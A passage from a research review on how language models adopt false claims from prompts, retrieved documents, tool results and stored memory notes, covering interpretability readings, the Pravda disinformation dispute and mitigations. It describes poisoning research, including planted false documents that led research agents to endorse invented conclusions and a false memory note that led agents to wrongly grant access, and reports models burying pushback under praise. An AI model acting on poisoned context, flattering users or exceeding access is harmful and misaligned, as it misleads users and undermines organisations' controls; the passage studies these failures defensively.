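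Another experiment gives better evidence that the models had the knowledge to object. The researchers took 500 of the student and professor prompts for each model and language, started the reply with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. The models then objected more often, and in English some did so as often as they did under direct verification. The phrase contains no information about sunspots or Beijing, so the models must already have known enough to object. But some of the gains came with more objections to true statements, which suggests that the phrase also makes models more suspicious in general.

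The Qwen models may show a small gap because they already do something similar. More than 95% of their written reasoning contained the word "wait", compared with 2.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

A model may internally treat a claim as doubtful, but this matters little to the user if the reply hides it. Across all models, 29.4% of replies to the student and professor mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, and the pushback usually came second. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 60.1%. In a study with 300 crowdworkers, English speakers rated a false statement as inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after reading a reply with indirect pushback, compared with 46.7% after an explicit refutation. German speakers gave similar ratings, but explicit refutation didn't reliably change the ratings of Chinese speakers.

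### What models say about their reasons

The simplest way to find out why a model gave an answer would be to ask it. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* checked such explanations with a *leave-one-out* test, which removes one document at a time and measures how much Llama-3.1-70B's probability of "yes" changes:

influence of document *j* = | P(yes, all documents) − P(yes, all documents except *j*) |

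The model had to say which document would have the most impact if removed, replying only with a number. Suppose the probability is 70% with all nine documents, 55% without document 3, and 78% without document 7. Removing document 3 changes the probability by 15 points and removing document 7 changes it by 8, so document 3 is the right answer if the others matter less. On a sample of 200 questions, the model was right only 26% of the time.

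That is a poor result, but the test is harsh. If two documents make the same argument, removing either may change nothing, so the test credits neither, even if that argument decided the answer. If several documents have nearly equal influence, naming the second most influential counts as a complete failure. The model also had no room to reason and had to predict its own behavior on a prompt it hadn't seen. Many people would struggle to say which of nine articles had most affected their opinion. Still, a model's statement that it relied on a document doesn't establish that it did.

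This matters for Sutradhar and Roger's results on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They placed a false fact in a labeled field of the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, and then gave the model tasks that depended on it. For example, the false fact might be that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the user might ask for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital or an estimate of its elevation. A judge model checked whether the answer followed the false fact and whether the reply or the written reasoning mentioned the fact's source.

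When the unmodified model went along with a false fact in these tasks, it nearly always attributed it to the prompt. It did so less consistently in a separate test with 80 facts. In that test, it followed the false fact in 30% of responses, and in more than a quarter of those (8% of all responses) it did not mention the prompt as the source.

A model that credits the prompt for a claim may be deferring to it, but it may also believe the claim. Someone who learns a country's capital from an encyclopedia may both believe it and cite the encyclopedia. Challenging the claim is more informative. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model what it knew about the false statement and whether it was accurate, then objected twice, saying that reliable sources contradicted it. The unmodified model asserted the claim at the start and still held it at the end in 0.6% of conversations, or about 2 out of 320. Since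 the opening question asked about accuracy, the model may have rejected many of the claims before any objection. In that case, the result agrees with those from the verification prompts in *Pushback in a Haystack* but adds little evidence about how the model responds to pressure.

According to Sutradhar and Roger, Slocum and colleagues also found that putting a false fact in a model's prompt doesn't produce a belief that passes all three of their tests.

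### Internal readings of falsity

Researchers can also look for signs of disbelief that never appear in a reply. A language model processes text through layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers at every word. The model's final output step uses the last layer's numbers to predict the next word. The *logit lens* applies that step to an earlier layer's numbers to show which words they would make most likely. Sutradhar and Roger used a refinement, the *Jacobian lens*, which first converts the earlier layer's numbers into the form the final layer uses.

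At each layer, they took the ten highest-ranked words or word parts and counted those that expressed falsity in English or Chinese, such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. Just after the unmodified model had read a false fact, the average was 0.534, or about one falsity word in every two lists of ten, compared with 0.007 after a true fact.

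The signal therefore differed between true and false facts before the model wrote anything. Calling a statement a fact didn't remove the signal. For a separate set of false statements, it averaged 1.74 when the statement stood alone in the system prompt and 1.46 when it was in the field labeled as facts.

The averages combine claims the model adopted with claims it rejected, so they don't show that it adopts claims while knowing they are false. If it adopted 30% of the claims, the whole signal could come from the other 70%. Sutradhar and Roger could test this by reporting the two groups separately.

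They also took readings throughout a reply, which would be more relevant. But the unmodified model didn't act as if the false fact were true, so for that case they used replies written by a different version of the model. Those readings show how the unmodified model processes someone else's false answer, but not what happens when it gives a false answer of its own.

Their results support measuring adoption and assessment separately, at least in one small model. They don't show how often a larger assistant disbelieves what it repeats from a web page.

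### Copying and recall inside the model

A model may also adopt a claim by copying it, without judging whether it is true. Each layer of a language model contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to the current position, and *feed-forward networks*, which hold much of the stored knowledge. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the final total sets the probability of each possible next word. Because the outputs are added, researchers can work out how much each head shifts the prediction toward one word or another.

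Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, did this with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. For each head they calculated:

push toward the stored answer = (head output · vector for "Warsaw") − (head output · vector for "London")

The dot denotes the dot product of two lists of numbers, which is larger when the head's output favors that word. Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads (16 in each of 24 layers). Most varied from prompt to prompt, but some consistently favored the stored answer and others the answer in the text. Yu and colleagues called these *memory heads* and *in-context heads*.

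They then changed the strength of individual heads. When they multiplied part of one memory head's calculation by a negative number, to reverse and weaken it, the model gave the city in the text on 88% of about 63,000 prompts and the stored capital on 4%. The prompts contained the same evidence as before, so a model can switch to a different answer without any new reason to believe it.

Shifting the model in the opposite direction, toward its stored answers, worked less well. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that strengthening the heads that favor stored answers in Pythia-1.4B never raised the share of those answers above 20%.

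That may be because some of these heads don't recall facts. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found several heads in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, that strongly promoted a false word from the prompt, and two that opposed it. Surprisingly, those two also attended mainly to the false word. An earlier study had found that they suppress copying, so they probably make the stored answer more likely by suppressing the false word. Disabling both heads cut the share of stored answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

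According to *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, the heads might suppress only words that the model considers false, or they might suppress any copying from the prompt, including copying of true statements. The paper suggests that one of the two heads in GPT-2 small may suppress copying in general. If so, resisting a false passage is no better evidence of what the model believes than adopting it would be, at least in a model like this one.

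Many teams have since studied conflicts between text and a model's stored knowledge, including Jin and colleagues in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024). *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identifies only two notable studies of conflicts within stored knowledge. Such internal conflicts matter here too, because a model that has learned two incompatible answers may have no single assessment for a passage to change.

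Newer work makes the division between memory heads and in-context heads look less stable. Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li and colleagues, who built the ParaConflict benchmark in 2025, saw heads switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, so adjusting one head may not steer a model reliably. When Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to their 31 models, they found that in every family the stored answer and the text's answer separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. This helps researchers decide which layers to study, but the late separation could reflect copying, deference or a changed assessment.

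Feed-forward networks may also help a model's stored knowledge override a document. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, compared answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that contradicted an accurate document with answers that agreed with one. A group of feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers was more active when the answer contradicted the document, and weakening these networks made such answers less likely.

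They classified the answers that the model had given without any document, so the contradicting answers were wrong and the agreeing ones were right. The extra activity might therefore partly reflect whatever makes a question hard. Weakening parts of a model can also make many kinds of text less likely, so the test would be more convincing if the agreeing answers stayed likely under the same treatment.

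These findings don't explain why coherent or repeated claims are so effective. Fouilhé and colleagues come closest to explaining the effect of coherence, because they measured both answers and internal activity. They replaced the bare sentence about a capital with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same false claim. Models gave the false answer more often in all 31 cases. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

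Extra length can't account for this in general. Putting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question instead raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%, but some Qwen3 and Ministral models then gave the false answer less often, by as much as 28 and 39 points. Coherence had a more consistent effect, but the main findings don't connect it to particular attention heads or layers. A coherent passage might strengthen copying, weaken recall or make the claim seem more likely, and any of these would raise the rate of false answers.

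The evidence on repetition is thinner still. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* does not examine the model's internal workings, although it calls for research on them. A reasonable guess is that each copy gives the copying heads another place to find the same words, which would raise adoption without making the claim seem truer to the model. Researchers could test this by showing a model one, two and five copies of a claim and recording both the heads' push toward it and the falsity reading. If the push grew while the reading stayed the same, repetition would be changing the model's answer without changing what it takes to be true.

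## False passages in search agents and on the live web

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave a model a fixed text and asked for an answer straight away. A *research agent* instead breaks a question into searches, reads the results, takes notes and writes a report. The extra steps could help, because the agent can look for other sources before it accepts a claim. But a false claim can also enter at more points, and the agent's notes may not record where it came from.

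### One false document in a research task

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often agents endorse a false conclusion after finding a document that supports it. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a collection of research questions, and built the documents with a system they call MisKnow-Agent:

1. The model DeepSeek-V4 Pro invented one false conclusion for each task, with specific numbers.
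2. It wrote documents supporting the conclusion in four styles (a paper, a news article, a blog and a social media post), under the names of invented institutions with high, medium or low authority.
3. Five models with web search checked each document. If any of them judged the central claim to be real, DeepSeek revised the document.
4. The researchers checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative sources, confirmed that they were false, and removed poor documents.

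With five institutions at each level of authority, there were 60 documents per task, or 6,000 in total, of which 5,933 remained. One task is to work out how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. According to the false documents, a 2024 release of the chemistry program Gaussian has a new keyword that solves the problem, raises accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already used by 92% of research groups in the field.

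The researchers added such documents to the search results of two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each framework with three models. A report counted only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own, which is what adoption means here. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored the reports and matched the human verdict on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

Without planted documents, no report endorsed a false conclusion. With one planted document, 54.7% did, averaged over the six combinations of framework and model.

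The 0% shows that the documents caused the adoptions, but not that the agents already knew the claims were false, since no agent would invent the same keyword and percentages by chance. Web pages also rarely deny that a software feature exists when nobody has claimed it does. On tasks like this one, the agent had neither a firm stored answer nor a page contradicting the claim, so the test is closer to Schuster and colleagues' invented birthdays than to the question about the capital of France.

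Still, the three models that ran the agents were among the five that had checked the documents, and all five had classified every document in the final set as misleading. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote the documents, classified them as misleading, and then endorsed their conclusions in 60% of its reports with WebThinker and 65% with DeerFlow. Checking was easier because the models only had to find out whether a given claim was real. As agents, they had to write a report, and their searches could return the planted documents again. This fits *Pushback in a Haystack*, where models objected more when asked to verify a claim.

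An agent can avoid a false conclusion by never finding the document or by finding it and not accepting it. Zhu and colleagues separated the two:

adoption rate = share of tasks in which the agent retrieves a planted document × adoption rate in those tasks

The table shows the results with up to three high-authority documents in the style of a paper.

| Framework and model | Retrieved a planted document | Adopted after retrieval | Adopted overall |
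|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

Intern-S1-Pro adopted far fewer false conclusions with WebThinker than with DeerFlow, mostly because it missed the false documents more often, not because it judged them better. An agent that misses false documents may also miss good ones. General ability didn't predict resistance to false documents. Of the three models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest on a broad index of model performance, but Qwen3.5-397B adopted the fewest false conclusions in both frameworks.

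### Authority, style and timing

Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources and left its web search on. The table compares the agent with the average of the six open combinations.

| Planted documents | Open frameworks | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
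| High authority, paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

The comparison of authority levels is fairly well controlled, because the instructions for writing the documents demanded the same quality at every level and changed only the apparent publisher. Readers should trust a research institute more than an enthusiasts' forum, so some drop in acceptance is reasonable. But the open frameworks still accepted a forum's unsupported claim almost half the time, which is too often. Gemini's 8% shows that an agent can discount such a source heavily.

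The styles compared differ in content as well as tone. In the chemistry example, the paper describes tests on 100 systems and a survey of 327 research groups, while the post states the main claims in a few lines. Agents may have preferred the paper for its extra detail. Blogs also beat news articles in five of the six open combinations and in Gemini, which is odd if agents prefer official-looking documents. The example blog opens with the user's problem, choosing a field direction for a freely oriented catalyst, whereas the news article opens with an announcement from an institute. The preference for relevance that Wan and colleagues found could explain why blogs did better, but Zhu and colleagues didn't measure it.

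Position in the search results made almost no difference. Adoption was 66.2% with the planted documents at the top of the list, 65.5% with them in their natural order of relevance, and 64.5% with them at the bottom. The agents received all the results, about ten per search, so these figures say nothing about a page that ranks too low to appear at all. (The main test used the same kind and number of documents and gave 61.0%, so gaps of a few points between these experiments probably mean little.)

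The timing of the documents mattered far more. Agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 44.2% when they could appear only in later searches. When the researchers added the documents to the end of the last list of results, just before the agent wrote its report, adoption rose to 85.5%, ranging from 77% to 94% across the six combinations.

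An early document probably has less influence because later searches may turn up better evidence, or because the agent may lose the claim as it condenses its notes. WebThinker, which breaks a task into smaller searches and compresses what it reads, adopted a claim from the first search in only 27.7% of its reports, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. But when the claim arrived just before writing, WebThinker adopted it in 87.7% of reports. So its apparent resistance probably comes from what happens between reading and writing, and much of that could be losing the claim rather than rejecting it.

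### Why more documents added little

Adoption in the open frameworks rose from 54.7% with one planted document to 59.5% with two and 61.0% with three, then fell to 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five. Repetition had a much stronger effect in short question answering, where a second copy of a table moved Schuster and colleagues' models by about 30 points, though several differences between the tests could account for this.

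The lack of a rival claim probably matters most. In Schuster and colleagues' work, the model had to choose between a repeated table and one that contradicted it. In a research task about an invented software feature, nothing directly contradicts the first document, so the second has no opposing claim to outweigh. It may also be that no number of similar documents would change the remaining reports, because the agent doubted the claim or had no use for it in its answer.

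Note-taking may also change the effect of repetition. In a short test, the prompt contains every copy of the claim when the model answers, but an agent that reads five documents with the same conclusion and figures may record them as a single finding. That would be the right way to treat five versions of one story, even if the agent did it only to save space. Researchers could check whether this happens by counting how often the claim appears in the notes the agent uses to write its report.

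Gemini's adoption rate, by contrast, doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, and stayed between 50% and 56% with four or five. Gemini received the documents as local sources, much like files that a user uploads, which might affect how it treats them. One document is therefore often enough for a system to adopt a false claim, but extra copies can make some systems more likely to adopt it.

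Zhu and colleagues use their documents to represent misleading pages that an agent might find by accident. Other researchers have shown that attackers can also steer a retrieval system's answers by planting text in its collection. Extra checking reduced adoption in DeerFlow but didn't eliminate it, as the next section explains.

### Claims that arrive as tool results

Agents receive search results and database records as *tool results*, messages marked as the output of software that the model has called. If models trusted this format more than ordinary text, the same false claim would be more dangerous in an agent than in a chat. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 trusts tool results more, using three small studies in August 2026.

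In each conversation, Claude was asked for the code assigned to an item with a meaningless name. It could answer AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN, and a message contained a wrong code. The table shows how often Claude gave the wrong code from the message.

| Where the wrong code appeared | August 9 | August 13 | August 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | | |
| An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | |
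| A tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | | |
| Plain text in the user's message | | | 60 of 60 |

Whether Claude follows a text seems to depend on whether the task presents it as material for the answer. This may explain why tool results looked authoritative on August 9 and 13. The user had told Claude to retrieve a particular record, and the tool result was that record, while the assistant's earlier statement was just a remark. On August 14, Bronder announced two records in advance, one as a tool result and one as plain text, and told Claude to inspect both. Claude followed the plain text every time. Tool results could still have a small advantage, but this test could not detect it because plain text had already reached 100%.

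Claude had no evidence that the code was wrong, and following the only record available is a sensible way to do the task, so these numbers don't show that it is gullible. In most of the cases where it adopted the code, it could have been deferring to the record without believing it. The result for the "unchecked" label is more troubling. The label didn't reduce the number of wrong codes, but when the record held the right code, Claude gave it in only 3 of 12 conversations with the label, compared with 11 of 12 without it. These samples are small, and the label came with nine other added fields. The fall from 14 to 7 in four days is another reason not to put much weight on the exact rates.

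In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude a second tool that could check the code. Claude used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code. The tool was always right, and using it carried no penalty. A research agent's only check may be another search, which can return the same false document.

### Hearsay in stored notes

Many agents also keep notes between conversations. Products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to condense each conversation into short facts, which the agent retrieves later. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that condensing removes signs of doubt. After a user mentioned that Alice had been promoted, the stored note was "Alice's clearance is admin". Kwon tried five wordings of the remark, and both products turned every one into a firm statement.

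To see whether this matters, Kwon built an agent that could grant a request for access, deny it or pass it to a person. Alice was really only a viewer. Kwon wrote the false note in different ways and recorded what share of all requests five models wrongly granted:

| Wording of the note | Wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% in all five models |
| The same, credited to the "system of record" | 81% in all five models |
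| The same, credited to a user | 79–81% in four models, 47% in Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Alice is *reportedly* an admin | 81% in four models, 68% in Llama 3.1-70B |
| Alice is *probably* an admin | 0% in the two Claude models, 24–40% in the others |

The 81% comes from the mix of requests, so the agreement between models is less striking than it looks. The differences between wordings are more informative. The models were cautious about claims marked "probably", but they treated claims marked "reportedly" almost like plain facts, although the word only means that somebody said so. GPT-5.4, a more capable model, almost always discounted hearsay.

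Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B also explained their decisions. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama granted a request based on the "reportedly" note, they never mentioned the uncertainty. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases but still granted the request.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident a note sounds and ignore its source. That seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results on authority, and with Schuster and colleagues' finding that models prefer government sources to private individuals. But Kwon's agents saw only one claim about Alice's clearance, so they had no other source to compare it with. When Kwon added an official directory that listed her as a viewer, the three models tested followed the directory every time. Sources may matter to these models mainly when two claims conflict.

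Outdated notes can cause the same problem without an attacker. Kwon also wrote conversations in which Alice really had been an administrator but later lost that status. If the correction came up in the same conversation, both products updated the note, and the agent granted no improper requests. If it didn't, the old note remained, with nothing to show its age. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of all requests with mem0. With LangMem it wrongly granted 75%, which was every request that went beyond Alice's real clearance.

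These rates describe scenarios that Kwon constructed, and he doesn't estimate how common the problem is in practice. An organization might also want its agent to rely on stored clearances, in which case an agent that granted the request would be behaving correctly on bad data. Storing the hedged remark verbatim stopped Sonnet from granting the requests, but the other four models kept granting them as before.

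### Errors that return in generated articles

An agent's report may end up on the web, where another agent finds it. Liu (2026) simulated this in *When Generated Information Returns* by having four models write short articles about disputed facts over five rounds. One disputed fact was whether NASA held a 2015 briefing on Mars in Washington (the correct answer) or Houston.

In every round, each writer received six items with the false version and two with the true one. From the third round on, one group of writers also read the two articles from the previous round, while a comparison group read more of the original material instead. The table shows how the final articles treated the false claim, for 12 facts and 96 articles in each group.

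| Final articles | Original material only | With earlier articles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.3 points (2.1 to 13.5) |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 | −8.3 points (−22.9 to 6.3) |
| Explicitly reject it | 15 | 18 | +3.1 points (−3.1 to 10.4) |

Liu interprets the results to mean that recycling keeps a false claim in circulation but makes writers less willing to endorse it. Only the increase in complete false claims is clearly distinguishable from zero. Endorsement may really have fallen, since a second model that labeled the articles also found a drop, but 12 facts are too few to be sure.

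False accounts outnumbered true ones three to one, yet fewer than a quarter of the articles endorsed the false claim. Most reported it as something people were saying. Models often follow the majority when they must choose one answer, but they can report a disagreement when writing an article. Reporting the false claim is better than adopting it, but nearly every article still repeated it in full, and the next model to read the article may drop the attribution, as Kwon's memory products did.

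Liu also tried removing the false detail from earlier articles, for instance by changing "in Houston" to "in one location". Later articles repeated the unrejected error about as often as before. In one of two samples, it appeared in 36 of 48 articles both with and without the edit. But the six false accounts still supplied the detail in every round, so later articles could still pick it up from them. The result is therefore weak evidence about a web where old articles are the only remaining source of an error.

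### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known evidence from the live web concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the network had 150 sites, which only copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read them. The Decoder cited an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one site. Yet the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation.

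NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that a propaganda network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Its report concludes that the network's intended audience is AI, and takes this result as evidence of a deliberate strategy, often called *LLM grooming*, to fill search results and training data with propaganda.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticizing NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for choosing obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. On April 22, 2025, they ran their own test of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using 13 questions and asking each chatbot every question eight times. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did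 both.

The citations depended heavily on the question:

| Type of question | Example | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 0 of 96 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 14 of 160 |
| Obscure claims from Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | 20 of 160 |

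Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to *data voids*, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. When a chatbot searches for a claim on such a topic, it may find only the sites that invented or copied the claim. The researchers argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on well-known subjects too.

That last step is doubtful, because mass publication should work best where nothing opposes it, so a successful campaign would leave much the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues' results support this, since a single false document was enough for most reports when no source contradicted it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them. Lawfare describes mass publication and data voids as working together,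 with false stories spreading across fringe sites until they dominate a subject that few others cover. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the research group ISD, also starts from the possibility that hostile states target such gaps.

Citations are also a poor test of grooming through training data, because a model that learned a false claim in training has no page to cite. Of the 21 false answers in Alyukov and colleagues' test, 17 didn't use a Pravda link as support, including 14 from Gemini, which never cited Pravda. Those 17 answers could come from other websites, training or error. DFRLab, in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train models, and reported further signs that models had taken in the content. Influence through training is therefore possible, but finding pages in an archive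 doesn't show how much they change a model's answers.

The gap between 33% and 5% is probably due largely to the questions. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether each claim was true and requested sources, and models are most likely to object when asked this way. People who take a false claim for granted, or who ask for a summary of a subject, may get worse answers. NewsGuard's rate is biased upward, because it comes from stories selected for being false and widely laundered. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. Results also vary by chatbot. In a May 2025 audit of claims from the Pravda network, NewsGuard found that Claude gave false information on only 3 of 45 prompts and never cited a Pravda site, although NewsGuard reported in 2026 that Claude had become worse at handling Russian claims.

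Later tests haven't settled the dispute. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots tested in January 2026 repeated more than 28% of false claims. The ten claims were about the news in general, so this result can't be compared with the 33% for Pravda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), conducted with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, which is close to the definition of a data void. If chatbots do better than that, they aren't simply repeating whatever a search returns.

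Data voids better explain which questions produce Pravda citations. But Alyukov and colleagues' title goes too far in attributing these citations to "information gaps, not manipulation", because someone has to publish the false story that fills the gap. A better test would compare equally obscure false claims, some published many times by the Pravda network and others found on only one or two small sites. If chatbots repeated both kinds equally often, the gap in coverage alone would explain the failures, but if they repeated the mass-published claims more often, the volume of propaganda would matter too.

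## Ways to make models weigh passages by their evidence

If publishing a false story many times makes chatbots more likely to repeat it, the simplest remedy is to delete the duplicates before the model reads them. Other remedies change the prompt, the model's training, or what happens after the model starts to answer. Many of them can also make a model reject corrections it should accept.

### Before the model reads

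Software can easily remove exact copies, such as Schuster and colleagues' repeated tables. Rewordings are harder to catch because two versions of a paragraph may share no sentences.

A system can instead convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then drop passages whose numbers are too similar. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* used this method to remove near-duplicate questions from its dataset, with a similarity cutoff of 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. But two newspapers that independently confirm the same fact will also produce similar passages, so a cutoff low enough to catch reworded copies will also delete one of the newspapers' reports. With the likelihood ratios of 3 used earlier, a reader who starts out 10% confident in the claim would reach 25% with one report, instead of 50% with both. Schuster and colleagues also warn against removing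 duplicates without considering their sources.

A better filter would trace passages to their origins and give all those from one origin the combined weight of a single source. Credits and links can help identify the origin when a site names the agency it copied. Shared errors can also point to a common origin, since independent writers seldom invent the same figure. A filter that counts publishers would treat five of Zhu and colleagues' planted documents as five sources, because each names a different invented institution. But their example documents about the chemistry program all give the same percentages, which a filter could detect. Accurate reports also repeat exact figures, so matching figures are only a reason to check for a common origin.

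*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* recommends removing duplicates, shuffling the order of documents and deliberately retrieving dissenting ones, but tests none of these. It argues for dissenting documents because rewordings had less effect in its balanced prompts.

Finding dissent isn't always possible. To build the dataset, the researcher turned each question into a positive and a negative statement and searched Google for both. He had chosen contested questions, but still had to drop 313 of 1,948 because the searches didn't find a valid document for each side. Dissent would be even harder to find for an obscure invented claim, because nobody has denied it. On a settled question, showing both sides may mislead. A system that always supplies one page saying that vaccines cause autism and one saying that they don't would make the two positions look evenly matched.

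### Instructions in the prompt

Schuster and colleagues tried telling models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility before choosing. They also told the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice".

This moved the models back toward the government's table. It also reduced the effect of one user's repeated table more than the effect of two users' identical tables, as it should, because a second user may add some evidence, unlike a repeat from the same user. But in most cases the models didn't return to their original ranking of sources.

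The test may underestimate how well the instruction works, because the forced-choice format did not let the models list and compare the sources as the prompt asked. A model that reasons before answering might follow the instruction better.

### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B to answer as if the copy weren't there. They used two versions of the model. The *teacher* stays unchanged and sees each table once. The *student* starts out identical, but training adjusts a small set of added weights. It sees the same prompt twice, once as it is and once with one of the tables repeated. Training minimizes this loss:

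loss = λ · D(teacher without copy ‖ student without copy) + (1 − λ) · D(teacher without copy ‖ student with copy)

The first term keeps the student close to the original model when nothing is repeated, so that the student doesn't lose its ranking of sources. The second term pushes the student's answer to the prompt with the copy toward the teacher's answer to the prompt without it. λ is set to 0.2, which gives the second term four times the weight of the first.

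D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two possible answers, where the teacher gives the first a probability of *p* and the student gives it *q*, it is:

D = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the teacher gives a newspaper's answer a probability of 80%. If repeating the rival table lowers the student's probability to 50%, D is 0.19. If the student's probability falls only to 75%, D is 0.007, so the loss penalizes large shifts far more than small ones.

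The training used 1,500 pairs of tables about 12 entities, credited to newspapers and private people. The researchers tested the result on the other 361 entities, with governments and social media users as the sources. They also trained the student for another 200 steps on the first term alone and added a prompt about credibility at test time. The table shows the average of seven training runs, in percentage points.

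| Gemma-3-4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a government table over an unsourced one | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Shift when the unsourced table appears twice | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for a government table over a social media one | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Shift when the social media table appears twice | 33.2 | 7.2 |

In the comparison with unsourced tables, training and prompt together cut the repetition effect by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference. Subtracting each repetition effect from the corresponding preference shows that the model favored the repeated unsourced table by about 16 points before training, but favored the government table by about 12 points afterwards. When the repeated table came from social media, the trained model favored the government table by only about 2 points.

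The method trains a model to match the answer the teacher gives when no source is repeated. This makes the model consistent but doesn't improve its ranking of sources, so a model that trusted the wrong sources would learn to keep trusting them. Training also used exact copies of tables, and Schuster and colleagues say they don't know whether the benefit extends to more realistic conflicts. The obvious next test would be to use reworded copies.

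### An earlier attempt to train a detector

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to train a model to identify documents it shouldn't rely on. They started with FiD, a question-answering model built on T5 that processes each retrieved document separately before combining them. They added a small classifier that predicts whether someone has altered a document, and trained both parts together on the sum of three losses. The first measures errors in the answers, the second measures errors in classifying single documents, and the third compares the altered and original documents for the same question, so that the more numerous originals don't dominate.

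They altered documents by substituting entities and varied the share of documents altered. They also tested GPT-3.5, first telling it to find the altered documents itself, then giving it the classifier's predictions. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Documents altered | FiD | FiD with classifier | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 told to find them | GPT-3.5 with classifier's verdicts |
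|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.2 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 56.3 |
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 38.4 | 41.6 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 | 24.2 | 26.8 | 28.6 |

The classifier helped most when the most documents were altered, and it barely hurt FiD's performance when all of them were genuine. GPT-3.5 gained little from looking for altered documents itself. When a quarter of the documents were altered, only 32% of those GPT-3.5 flagged were among them, which is barely better than flagging at random. About 96% of the documents the classifier flagged were altered, though it missed about a third of the altered ones.

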